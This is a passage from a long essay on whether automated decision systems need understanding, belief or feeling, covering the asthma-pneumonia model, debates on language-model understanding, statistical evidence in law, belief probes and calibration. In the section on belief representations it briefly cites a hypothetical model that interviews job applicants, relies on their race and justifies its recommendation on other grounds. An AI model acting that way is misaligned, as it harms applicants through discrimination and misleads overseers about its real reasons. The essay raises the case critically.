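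They went ahead with logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues applied a more flexible method to data on 14,199 patients from the same project. The model adds up a score for each fact about a patient, plus scores for some pairs of facts, and converts the total into a probability:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total score))

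If the total without asthma is −2.2, the risk is about 10%. An asthma contribution of −0.8 lowers the total to −3.0 and the risk to 5%. A doctor who knows that asthma raises the risk can change the contribution to +1.2, which brings the total to −1.0 and the risk to 27%. These contributions are also invented. The model scored 0.857, slightly higher than the methods that can't be read this way, so in this case the researchers didn't have to give up accuracy for a readable model.

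The readable model didn't understand pneumonia any better than the neural networks did, but it let people see the pattern, and they could explain it because they knew what hospitals did with asthma patients. People noticed the asthma rule because it was surprising, so this kind of checking could easily miss a misleading pattern that matched what doctors expected. The new model also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, probably for similar reasons, and both links had gone unnoticed in the original project.

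### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Defenders of opaque medical AI argue that doctors have never met the standard of explanation that critics demand of machines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without a settled explanation. Doctors have also relied on theories that were wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that it did not. The defenders conclude that, because we know so little about the causes of disease, we should care mainly about whether a method works, and that more patients will die if we choose a less accurate system because we can explain it.

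They also answer the asthma case by saying that the model correctly predicted who would die given the usual care, and that the mistake was using it to decide who needed care. The lesson is to establish exactly which task a system can do and restrict it to that task. Someone could even have used the predictions to find patients for whom the usual care wasn't enough.

This is a good diagnosis of what went wrong, but it makes the comparison with lithium less helpful to the case for opaque systems. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, and compare the results. The trial tests an intervention, so doctors can rely on its result without knowing the mechanism. The pneumonia models had passed only a test of prediction. In a comparable test, a model would decide admissions for some patients and doctors would decide for others, and researchers would then count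 the deaths in each group.

The project did aim for a clinical trial, and a trial of the uncorrected model would have exposed the asthma problem, but only because patients died. It could also have missed a problem in a smaller group. If a trial sent home 20 pregnant women, and this raised each woman's risk of dying from 2% to 10%, there would be a 12% chance that none of them died (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), and one or two deaths might look like bad luck. A doctor who understood why pregnant women had done well in the past could foresee the danger without a trial.

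Accuracy can be enough when researchers have tested the decision itself in the groups it will affect. Until then, someone has to understand the difference between what the data record and what the decision will change, though the system itself need not. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the debate, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. A doctor who works with the system can sometimes supply the understanding it lacks.

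### Judgement and pattern completion

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith would want more than a well-tested system. His 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes reckoning from judgement. Reckoning is calculation with representations, such as working out a risk from 46 facts about a patient, and computers are extremely good at it. Judgement also requires treating the representations as possibly mistaken descriptions of a world, and being committed to how that world is.

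The pneumonia models fit his description of reckoning. They calculated with a column labelled "asthma" and would have done the same if someone had mislabelled it. The doctors wanted to know what had happened to the patients, but it is less clear what else their commitment contributed. If commitment means being ready to check one's picture of the world and give it up when it fails, engineers could try to build it and testers could look for it. If it also means caring about the patients, that might explain why the doctors bothered to think about the rule, but they found the answer because they knew how hospitals treated asthma.

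A similar idea appears in a recent argument about language models. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, hold that human judgement is a commitment about the world, whereas a language model only completes patterns in text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, and the program picks one and repeats the process. They compare this to a random walk through a network of words. In their view a true continuation and a false one differ for the model only in how likely they are, so it never evaluates what it produces. They list seven differences:

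| Difference | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Perceive a physical and social world | Start from text |
| Parsing | Make sense of a whole situation | Split text into tokens |
| Experience | Use memories, concepts and an intuitive grasp of objects and minds | Use statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have emotions, goals and values | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes and what would have happened otherwise | Rely on surface correlations |
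| Metacognition | Monitor their uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Lack such monitoring and must always produce an output |
| Value | Express who they are and have something at stake | Predict text with nothing at stake |

They call the resulting condition "Epistemia", in which plausible language replaces evaluation and users feel they know something without having judged it. They think this is harmful even when the answers are correct, because nobody has evaluated them. A hospital might have this problem if its doctors stopped thinking about admissions and accepted whatever a fluent system recommended.

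The differences in causality and metacognition matter most here. A system that relied only on surface correlations would repeat the asthma mistake, and one that could not monitor its uncertainty could not reliably refer uncertain cases to a doctor. But how a model produces text is not enough to show what it can't do. A model that continues the phrase "4,817 plus 2,396 equals" could have memorised the answer or could add the numbers, and either way it would assign a high probability to 7,213. Both processes can be described as next-token prediction, so that description doesn't show that the model isn't adding. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that a model's "I'm not sure" is only a form of words, but if those words reliably appeared when the model was about to be wrong, a doctor could still use them to decide which cases to check.

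In *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (Scientific American, 2026), Quattrociocchi describes some of the experiments behind the claim. His team asked 50 people and six language models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. The models often reached conclusions similar to people's, but people justified theirs with facts, past events and experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns in language. The team also compared people and models on moral dilemmas and found that a model can reproduce human deliberation fairly well, including claims about what would have happened otherwise. Quattrociocchi doesn't name the six models in the article, so it's hard to judge how far the results apply to the systems people use now.

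In the news experiment, people and models gave different reasons for their ratings. But neither people nor models always report what led them to an answer, so these reasons are weak evidence of how either reached a rating. The moral dilemmas provide even less support. The models did well on them, and Quattrociocchi's conclusion that they were not deliberating comes from his view of how such models work, which the experiment didn't test.

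Other sceptics base their arguments on meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the field deeply divided on whether models understand, and explains a problem that Harnad raised in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find only symbols defined by other symbols, so at some point the symbols must connect to something outside language. *Why machines do not understand* (2023) argues that the relations between words, which models capture, exist only because people use words to talk about reality. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a text has literal meaning only if its producer has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

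Even if a model's sentences have no meaning, decisions based on them are not necessarily worse. Suppose a model produces the sentence "Asthma patients did well because they received intensive care, so do not send them home." A doctor can still read the sentence, check it and use it to save someone's life. The lack of meaning would be a reason not to use the model only if it also made such sentences less reliable, which people can test.

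### Looking inside the models

Beckmann and Queloz think research on the inner workings of language models makes the pattern-completion view increasingly hard to defend. They distinguish three levels of understanding. Conceptual understanding connects the many ways one thing can appear. Understanding the state of the world adds facts about how things are related, such as Marie Curie being a physicist. Principled understanding replaces separate facts with a rule that explains them.

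The main example offered of conceptual understanding comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that built it, found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. It appeared for descriptions in different languages and for pictures, and was strongest for that bridge. To test whether this was only a correlation, the researchers fixed the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Changing the pattern changed the model's answers, so the pattern helps produce what the model writes about the bridge.

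Some evidence for principled understanding comes from models that seem to have only memorised their training examples but, with further training, suddenly begin to get new ones right. When this happens, the model usually becomes simpler inside, as one would expect if it had replaced a long list of answers with a rule. This matters for decisions about unfamiliar cases, which a list of memorised answers wouldn't cover.

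These findings undermine the claim that a next-token predictor can't have anything like concepts or rules, but they don't establish that it will use them for a particular decision. Beckmann and Queloz stress that crude shortcuts remain in a model alongside more sophisticated mechanisms, and suggest asking which of them handles a given task. For the admission decision, a model would need to represent why asthma patients with pneumonia had died less often, and use this when someone proposed sending them home. A concept of asthma wouldn't be enough, and neither would the fact that these patients had died less often.

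A separate question is whether understanding requires sentience, the capacity for conscious experience, particularly experiences that feel good or bad. Inferentialist philosophers hold that grasping a concept consists largely of mastering its connections to other concepts. On this account, a person understands "asthma" if she knows what counts as evidence for it and what follows from it, neither of which requires feeling. The theory doesn't fit language models perfectly. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) points out that the theory deals in distinct propositions, while the models process continuous quantities. The paper also lists the distinction between sapience, the ability to reason with concepts, and sentience as a source of tension.

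Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that a system without any conscious experience could in principle have the more demanding capacities of a sense of justice and a conception of the good. The philosopher John Rawls considered these two capacities sufficient for being a person in political matters. The paper is about moral status, so its argument supports understanding without sentience only indirectly. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think current AI agents reason competently across many fields, but they don't think these agents have either capacity yet.

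### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Teachers can usually tell whether a student understands a concept from a few questions, because people get concepts wrong in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, put this formally. An interpretation f labels every possible example of a concept as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which the following holds for every interpretation a human might have:

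if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

The condition may fail for a language model, which could interpret a concept in ways that no human does. It might then answer every keystone question correctly and still get the concept wrong elsewhere. The researchers call this Potemkin understanding, after the villages that supposedly consisted of façades.

Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the time when producing an example that met certain conditions, and equally often when editing one. When they had to say whether something was an example, the published failure rate was 0.55, on a scale where 1 is the rate expected from guessing. Since a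 guesser is wrong half the time, the models were wrong in about 27% of cases.

In another test, a model produced an example of a concept and then judged, in a separate query, whether it was one. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and o3-mini, a model designed to reason before answering, in fewer than 2%. But a model could be consistent and still perform poorly. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, contradicted itself in only 2% of cases and failed at 39% of the production tasks and 52% of the editing tasks.

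All of these models appeared in 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so the failure rates are out of date. The researchers also didn't give the same tasks to people. They relied on examples of mistakes that they believed nobody who understood the concept would make. But students sometimes recite a definition and then misapply it, and without figures for people we can't tell how unusual the models' failures were.

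The main point holds despite these doubts, because it concerns what an exam can establish. A language model could correctly explain why correlation isn't causation and still send the asthma patient home. To find out whether the model would do this, a hospital would have to test it on admission decisions rather than questions about statistics.

### What behaviour can establish

Testers can tell from behaviour alone whether a system can apply its judgement to unfamiliar cases. The cases must be new to the system, so testers have to know something about its training data. They also need many different kinds of case, because the system's mistakes may not resemble a person's. A system that kept getting such cases right would have the ability to judge unfamiliar cases, whatever was going on inside it.

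Behaviour can also show whether a decider predicts the effects of interventions, if someone carries out the interventions and compares the results. Accurate past predictions are not enough, because the asthma model would have passed any test that left the patients' care unchanged. When the experiment would be too dangerous, people have to rely on what they know about causes or inspect how the system reached its answer.

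Noticing the limits of one's competence is the hardest of these abilities to test. The pneumonia data contain no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered every normal rate as zero. If another hospital entered a healthy rate of 80, the model would calculate a risk from a value that never appeared in its data. A tester who knew about the gap could enter 80 and check whether the system flagged the case for human review, and also that it didn't flag every patient. But she can only test for gaps she has thought of. Caruana and colleagues found this one when they noticed a strange shape in the model's graph for heart rate and went back to the data.

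## What belief contributes to a decision

A caseworker with a credence of 0.9 that a claimant's deposits paid for a funeral still has to approve or refuse the claim. According to decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, she would gain nothing by also believing it outright.

### Deciding with credences alone

In *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, Buchak traces expected utility theory to Pascal, who held that a gambler should choose the bet with the highest expected winnings. Later theorists replaced money with utility, a measure of how much someone values a result, and replaced the odds of dice and cards with the person's own credences. The modern rule applies to any action and uses credences but not beliefs. For each action, the person multiplies the utility of each possible result by their credence that it will happen and adds up the products, then chooses the action with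 the highest total.

In a criminal trial, let p be the court's credence that the defendant is guilty. C1 measures how bad it is to convict an innocent person, and C2 measures how bad it is to acquit a guilty one.

expected cost of convicting = (1 − p) × C1

expected cost of acquitting = p × C2

Convicting is at least as good as acquitting when its expected cost is no higher, which means

p ≥ C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

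If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the probability of guilt needed to convict is 10 ÷ 11, or about 0.91. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5, roughly the "more probable than not" standard in civil cases. People have to decide how bad each mistake is, but a program could calculate the threshold and apply it.

Many judges seem willing to think about proof in this way. *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) mentions a survey that asked judges to translate "beyond a reasonable doubt" into a probability. Over two thirds chose 0.95 or less, and almost a third chose 1. The formula would give a threshold of 1 only if letting a guilty person go did no harm.

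### Ninety-nine prisoners out of a hundred

Suppose 100 prisoners are in a yard when a riot breaks out. A guard sees that 99 join in and one doesn't, but he can't tell which one. A prosecutor picks a prisoner at random and charges him. The probability that he took part is 0.99, well above 0.91, yet most people would refuse to convict him.

The formula has a good defence here. If the court tried all 100 prisoners on this evidence, convicting them all would produce one wrongful conviction, which counts as 10 units of harm, while acquitting them all would produce 99 wrongful acquittals, which count as 99. Someone who accepts the ten-to-one ratio and still wants to acquit must think something other than these harms matters.

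Ross notes that psychologists have confirmed this reluctance in non-philosophers too, and call it the Wells effect after a 1992 study. The reluctance doesn't go away if the court demands a higher probability. A threshold above 0.99 would protect the prisoner, but would also rule out convictions based on a good eyewitness who is right 95% of the time.

An example from Buchak makes this especially awkward. You leave your phone in a seminar room with two people, Jake and Barbara, and it disappears. If you know only that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones, your credence that Jake took it should be 10 ÷ 11, exactly the threshold calculated above. If instead men and women are equally likely to steal, but a witness who is right 90% of the time says Jake took it, your credence should be 0.90, just below the threshold. A court that followed the formula could therefore convict Jake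 in the first case, where the only evidence against him is that he is a man, but would have to acquit him in the second, despite the eyewitness.

One can accept results of this kind, as *Statistical Evidence* (2022) does in arguing that statistics alone should be enough for a conviction. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* points out that courts base liability on statistics in lawsuits over toxic substances. But most philosophers who write about these cases have tried to explain what the evidence against the prisoner lacks.

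### The link between evidence and fact

Thomson thought statistical evidence lacked a causal connection to what the defendant did. In her main example, a cab weaves across the road at night and forces Mrs Smith into a parked car. The only evidence about whose cab it was is that Red Cab owns six out of ten cabs in town. A witness who said the cab looked red would supply a causal connection, because the cab's being red would explain why it looked red to him. A drunken party for Red Cab's drivers that evening would also supply one, because it would help explain the accident. Red Cab's share of the cabs doesn't help explain the accident, and the cab's being red doesn't explain that share.

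She accepts some statistical evidence. If the racial composition of an employer's workforce is very different from that of the local population, the difference can support a rejected applicant's claim of discrimination. An intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and the rejection.

An automated system could meet Thomson's condition, because the condition concerns the evidence, not the decider's mind. Software that recognises a rioter in camera footage relies on an image that his presence in the riot caused. A programmer could also prevent the software from using the proportion of prisoners who joined in. A system that combines everything into one score would be harder to check, because a score of 0.97 might come mostly from the footage or mostly from the man's age and record.

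Thomson still had to explain why the causal connection matters if it doesn't make guilt more probable. She compared verdicts with claims to know something. In her example, Alfred learns that his friend Bert holds 5 of the 100 tickets in a lottery, so the probability that Bert will lose is 0.95. If Alfred says "I know you're going to lose" and Bert throws the tickets away, Bert can complain even if he would have lost, because Alfred invited him to rely on a claim supported only by the odds. Alfred needed something closer to a guarantee, such as inside information that someone had torn up Bert's ticket stubs. In Thomson's view, jurors also do more than report a probability, because their saying "guilty" makes the defendant liable to punishment.

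This part of her account is harder to apply to software. A program could check that a camera was working and had a clear view, which is about as much of a guarantee as a court usually gets. But Thomson also expects the speaker to be more or less sure of having a guarantee, and that sounds like a belief.

### Whether the verdict would have changed

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, propose a different test. A belief is *sensitive* if the person most probably wouldn't have held it if it had been false. Suppose you buy a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning and conclude from the odds that it lost. Your belief is not sensitive, because you would have concluded the same thing if the ticket had won. If you instead conclude that it lost because you read the winning numbers in a newspaper, your belief is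 sensitive, because the newspaper would probably have printed your numbers if you had won. This is true even if the chance of a misprint is also one in a million.

The case against the prisoner fails the test. If he had stayed out of the riot, the guard would still have counted 98 or 99 rioters, and the court would still have convicted him. A reliable witness who identified him would probably not have done so if he hadn't taken part.

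A system doesn't need beliefs to pass a version of this test, just as a thermometer doesn't need them for its reading to depend on the temperature. Engineers could film staged disturbances in which a particular man sometimes takes part and sometimes stands aside, and see whether the software's finding changes. They would have to change what the man does rather than just edit his file, because a program might respond to a change in his cell number and still give the same answer whether or not he had rioted.

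Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask which of two legal systems you would choose for your children. In one, courts convict only when they know the accused is guilty. The other convicts fewer innocent people, but its verdicts don't amount to knowledge. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism, and they repeat the charge in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*. If they are right, a defendant should prefer an automated court that makes fewer mistakes to a human one that has knowledge.

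Their own reason for distrusting statistics concerns incentives. If prisoners know that the court will convict everyone in the yard, a prisoner there gains nothing by staying out of a riot, because he will be punished whatever he does. If the court instead relies on a camera that identifies 90% of rioters and wrongly identifies 2% of bystanders, staying out cuts his chance of punishment from 90% to 2%. The court's finding gives him a reason to stay out only if it depends on what he does, and that dependence also makes the finding sensitive.

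This argument justifies some suspicion of statistics but not a complete ban. Enoch and colleagues admit that incentives are often more complicated. If no crime would happen unless a particular person committed it, he knows he can stay out of court by not committing it, whatever evidence the court accepts. The argument also seems to leave out part of what bothers people about the prisoner, because convicting him would still seem unfair even if the riot was a one-off and nobody could have foreseen the court's method.

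In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their sensitivity test against Michael Pardo, who thinks safety matters instead. A belief is safe if it couldn't easily have been wrong. The choice between the two tests makes little difference for automation, because a system's findings could be safe or unsafe whether or not the system believed them.

### Knowledge and the possibility of an exception

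Sarah Moss's explanation depends more directly on the decider's state of mind. According to a review in Jotwell, she holds that proof beyond a reasonable doubt requires knowledge, and that knowing something requires being able to rule out the relevant possibilities in which it is false. In the riot case, one such possibility is that the defendant is the man who stayed out. The figure of 99 out of 100 makes this unlikely but doesn't rule it out, whereas a clear photograph of the defendant throwing a chair would.

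Software could check the evidence against each possibility on a list, perhaps better than a tired juror who never thinks of mistaken identity. But somebody has to decide which possibilities belong on the list, because a court that tried to rule out every identical twin and forged photograph would never convict anyone.

In *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, Smartt (2020) argues that Moss's account depends on a moral norm and that we should reject it. The norm, which Moss calls the rule of consideration, is that in many situations we should keep in mind that a person may be an exception to a generalisation about people like him. If the list of possibilities depends on a moral norm, then an automated system needs either moral judgement of its own or instructions from people who have it. The instructions might be short, such as "always consider that this prisoner may be the exception."

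The result may also not count as knowledge. On the traditional account, which Thomson sets out, a person knows something only if it is true, she believes it and she has a good enough reason to believe it. A system without beliefs could then rule out every relevant possibility and still not know that the prisoner was guilty. This would not seem to harm the prisoner, since the court would have examined everything that might have shown his innocence.

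### Belief and blame

Buchak thinks the cases show that belief can't simply be a high credence. If believing something meant having a credence of at least 0.95, we would believe of each of the 100 prisoners that he rioted, while also believing that one of them didn't. Evidence can even raise someone's credence in a claim while ending their belief in it. In one of her examples, a contestant on a game show believes, with a credence of 0.95, that she won't win, because a rival who hates her will choose the winner. She then learns that the organisers will instead pick the winner by a fair lottery with 100 tickets. Her credence rises to 0.99, but she stops believing that she won't win and believes only that she almost certainly won't.

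Belief matters, in Buchak's view, because we blame people for what we believe they did. If you have a 0.99 credence that someone stole a chocolate bar, and believe it, you blame them a little. If you have a 0.2 credence that someone stole money from a hungry orphan, you don't blame them at all. But if stealing the chocolate deserves 1 unit of blame and stealing from the orphan deserves 100, the expected amounts are 0.99 and 20, so blaming in proportion to expected guilt would mean blaming the second person about twenty times as much. Courts could likewise give two years for a 0.90 probability of guilt and four years for 0.95, but juries must instead say whether the defendant did it.

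Someone who wants to use only credences could answer that convicting an innocent person because of a group he belongs to is worse than convicting him on a witness's mistaken word. C1 in the formula would then be higher for statistical evidence, and would have to exceed 99 times C2 to protect the prisoner, while staying at 10 for eyewitnesses. Buchak replies that however high C1 was set, a strong enough statistic would still favour conviction, and that we still shouldn't blame a person when 99.9% of people like him are thieves. A programmer could avoid this problem by prohibiting all convictions based on group statistics alone. The prohibition would do for the verdict what Buchak wants belief to do, provided the program could recognise which evidence it covers. As Buchak points out, probabilities by themselves don't distinguish a cause from a mere correlation, so the program would need a separate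 record of what caused what.

A program might also need something like an outright finding. Buchak observes that someone who believed a prisoner took part has to admit he was wrong if he learns that the prisoner didn't. Someone who merely had a credence of 0.99 doesn't, since one case in 100 was always going to turn out that way. A program could store "this man took part" as settled, use it as a premise in later steps and log an error if it proved false. The stored finding would serve some of the functions of belief. It wouldn't amount to blaming the man if blame is an attitude such as resentment, as Buchak assumes. But she allows that jury verdicts and personal blame aren't directly analogous, and a court may be able to convict someone without resenting him.

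### Inner conviction and jurors' doubt

French law requires the judges and jurors who try serious crimes in the *cour d'assises* to examine their own state of mind. Before they deliberate, the presiding judge reads them an instruction from Article 353 of the Code of Criminal Procedure. It tells them to ask themselves, in silence, what impression the evidence has made on their reason, and it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. It ends with the question of whether they have an inner conviction (*intime conviction*).

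If an inner conviction is a conscious experience of certainty, a computer that isn't conscious can't have one. But this certainty doesn't protect the accused very well. A juror can be sincerely convinced by a man's accent or the way he sits, and such impressions seem to have misled the New York bail judges. Since 2012, French courts have had to give written reasons for a guilty verdict, so French law no longer relies on sincerity alone.

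The rule's history suggests a better argument for it. It replaced a system of legal proofs, in which fixed rules determined how much a confession or a second witness counted. A program that convicted people by fixed tests of evidence would bring back something like that system, including its trouble with cases the rules didn't foresee. The French rule lets jurors acquit when the evidence passes every test but they still aren't persuaded. A machine-learning system may not follow fixed tests, but unless it can provide reasons for its decisions, it has the old weakness of French jurors, who never had to say what convinced them.

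In a 2026 article, the political scientist Chakravarti argues that jurors must attend to the quality of their doubt, whereas an AI tool measures only its quantity. She begins with the film *Mercy*, in which an AI judge will execute a man unless he can reduce his "guilt score" from 97.5% to 92%. By the formula above, a threshold of 92% means executing an innocent person is only 11.5 times as bad as releasing a guilty one. Chakravarti objects to using any score. A juror with doubts must work out whether she needs more discussion or whether the evidence is too weak. She may also doubt whether the punishment is legitimate.

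Numbers can express some of these differences. A system could estimate how much its probability would change if another witness came forward, and ask for more evidence when the change might reverse the verdict. But this measure wouldn't always identify the doubt people have about statistics. Buchak compares two accidents involving buses. In the first, the only evidence is that one company runs 80% of the buses of the colour involved. In the second, two companies run equal numbers of these buses, and a witness who is right 75% of the time names one company. If another equally reliable witness then names the other company, the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.57 in the first case and from 0.75 to 0.50 in the second. The drops are almost the same size, although only the first case seems to lack the right kind of evidence. Chakravarti is therefore right that a single measure of uncertainty isn't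 enough, but a system could record separately how uncertain it is and why.

Doubts about the punishment would remain even if everyone knew what the defendant had done. Chakravarti draws on the legal historian James Whitman, who traces reasonable doubt to medieval Christians who feared that judging and punishing belonged to God. Whitman suggests that the need for a unanimous verdict gave jurors "moral comfort" by spreading the responsibility among twelve people. Jurors therefore have a good reason to want the rule, but it is less clear that the defendant has a reason to want jurors, since he gains little from their comfort unless their unease also makes them examine the case more carefully. If it does, the effect should appear in their verdicts.

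### Whether language models have beliefs

So far, automated systems seem able to meet the conditions on evidence without having beliefs, but language models might have them. One objection is that these models only complete patterns in text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution favoured people who reproduced, and people came to track the truth along the way. A model trained to predict text might also have come to track the truth, because doing so makes many sentences easier to predict.

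Researchers usually look for beliefs inside the model with a *probe*, a small separate program that receives the model's internal activity but not the sentence that caused it. The probe is meant to detect whether the model represents the sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that such a representation should meet, each a matter of degree.

*Accuracy* means that the representation is mostly right about settled facts the model should have learned. This is required because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. But accuracy on a test set can mislead. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France." When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France," accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would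 achieve. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

*Coherence* means that the representation fits together logically. If the model gives a high credence to a sentence, it should give a low one to its negation and a similarly high one to a paraphrase. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model's credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. The weakness of this test is that other properties are coherent too, so a model might instead be tracking what most Westerners believe.

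*Uniformity* means that the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on numbers or job applicants. This would let researchers read the model's beliefs on questions they can't answer themselves. The evidence so far is discouraging, though Herrmann and Levinstein call it weak. Marks and Tegmark found that truth seemed to correspond to different patterns of activity for positive and negative statements about cities. Uniformity is also partly a matter of convenience for researchers, since a model that stored truths in a more complicated way might still have beliefs that existing probes can't read.

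*Use* means that the representation affects what the model does. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. Researchers could alter its internal activity so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. Use is the most important condition for an automated decision. A model could accurately represent that a claimant's deposits paid for a funeral, yet refuse the grant for another reason. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that interviews job applicants, relies on their race and justifies its recommendation on other grounds.

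None of the four conditions requires consciousness, and an ordinary example suggests that belief doesn't either. The caseworker still believes that Paris is in France while she is thinking about bank deposits or sleeping without dreaming. A critic could reply that this is a belief only because she can bring it to mind, as with the inattentive driver in Moor's argument about deciding. But the critic would still have to explain what a grant decision loses if the system's representation is accurate, coherent and in use but can never become conscious.

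Herrmann and Levinstein looked for beliefs inside language models partly because the models' behaviour offered little evidence of them. They wrote in 2024 that language models didn't plan over long periods and kept no memory between conversations. That is no longer true of the agents Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe, which combine a model with tools and memory and pursue long, complex tasks. If such an agent recorded that a deposit was for a funeral and relied on this in every later step, its behaviour would be fairly good evidence of something like belief. But if it treated the deposit as funeral money in one step and wages in the next, there would be little point in saying it believed either.

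### Stated and internal confidence

Even someone who rejects talk of belief needs to know whether a system's credences are any good. A system is *calibrated* if the claims it gives a probability of 0.8 are true 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The threshold formula depends on calibration. Suppose a system reports a 0.95 probability of guilt in 100 cases, but only 80 of the defendants are guilty. Since 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.91, the court convicts them all. The 20 wrongful convictions produce a loss of 200, whereas acquitting everyone would have produced a loss of 80.

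People can be encouraged to report their credences honestly. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a payment scheme based on the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a forecast is. Someone who reports a credence of x receives

1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true, and 1 − x² dollars if it is false.

On average, a person whose real credence is 0.7 earns 79 cents by reporting 0.7 but only 70 cents by claiming to be certain. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this incentive doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it.

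But developers can build a similar incentive into training. Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), had models state their confidence with each answer and rewarded them for both correctness and a good Brier score. This improved calibration considerably without making the answers less accurate. Training that rewarded only correct answers often made calibration worse, because a lucky guess received the same reward as a well-founded answer. The tasks were question answering and mathematics, which have clear answers, so the result may not extend to a disputed grant claim.

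A model's stated confidence is what it writes, such as "I am 90% sure." Its internal confidence is usually measured by the probability it gives to the answer itself. The two can differ, so a person who reads only the text may be misled. Steyvers and colleagues, in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), compared models' internal confidence with how much people trusted the models' answers. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the models' internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models are old now, but an official who reads an automated recommendation could easily overestimate its accuracy in the same way.

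Calibration wouldn't help the prisoner, though. A system that gave each of the 100 men a 0.99 probability of guilt would be perfectly calibrated, because exactly 99 of them took part.

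## What feeling contributes to human decisions

A caseworker who reads about the dead aunt might feel so sorry for the claimant that she approves the grant without looking at the deposits. Partly for this reason, people have long treated feelings as a danger to good decisions. But since the 1990s, some neuroscientists have argued that people also decide badly when they feel too little. Their evidence comes mainly from patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion. If they are right, a system without feelings could lack something that good human decisions depend on, even if it understood the case and had accurate beliefs about it.

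### A man who could reason but not choose

The best-known of these patients appears under the name Elliot in *Descartes' Error*, a 1994 book by the neurologist Antonio Damasio. Elliot was in his thirties and had a family and a good job when he developed a brain tumour the size of a small orange. Surgeons removed it, along with the frontal brain tissue it had damaged. Much of the damage was in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the underside and inner surface of the front of the brain.

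Afterwards Elliot could still speak, remember and calculate, but he needed prompting to get ready for work. When he had to sort a client's documents, he might read one of them all day, or spend the afternoon wondering whether to sort by date, size or relevance. He lost his job. He put all his savings into a business with a partner his friends had warned him about, and it went bankrupt. He divorced, remarried and divorced again. He also lost his disability benefits because several professionals had declared his mental faculties intact. He got the benefits back after Damasio explained what the tumour had done.

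The professionals' mistake was reasonable, because Elliot's scores were average or superior on every part of a standard intelligence test. He also did well on tests that usually reveal frontal lobe damage, such as sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning.

Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver then tested whether Elliot still knew how social life works. Elliot could suggest ways to placate a spouse after breaking her flower pot, and could foresee what might happen if someone kept extra cash a bank teller had given them by mistake. He did at least as well as healthy people. In an interview that grades moral reasoning in five stages, he scored between the fourth and fifth, which Damasio called an excellent result. But most of these tasks only required him to list options or predict outcomes, not to choose. After one session in which he had proposed many workable options, he added, "And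 after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

Damasio eventually noticed that Elliot talked calmly about his own ruin and seemed less upset by it than Damasio was. After another researcher showed Elliot pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, he said that such things had once moved him but no longer did. Damasio suspected that this lack of emotion was connected to Elliot's trouble making decisions. Without emotional reactions, Elliot might have been unable to value one option above another.

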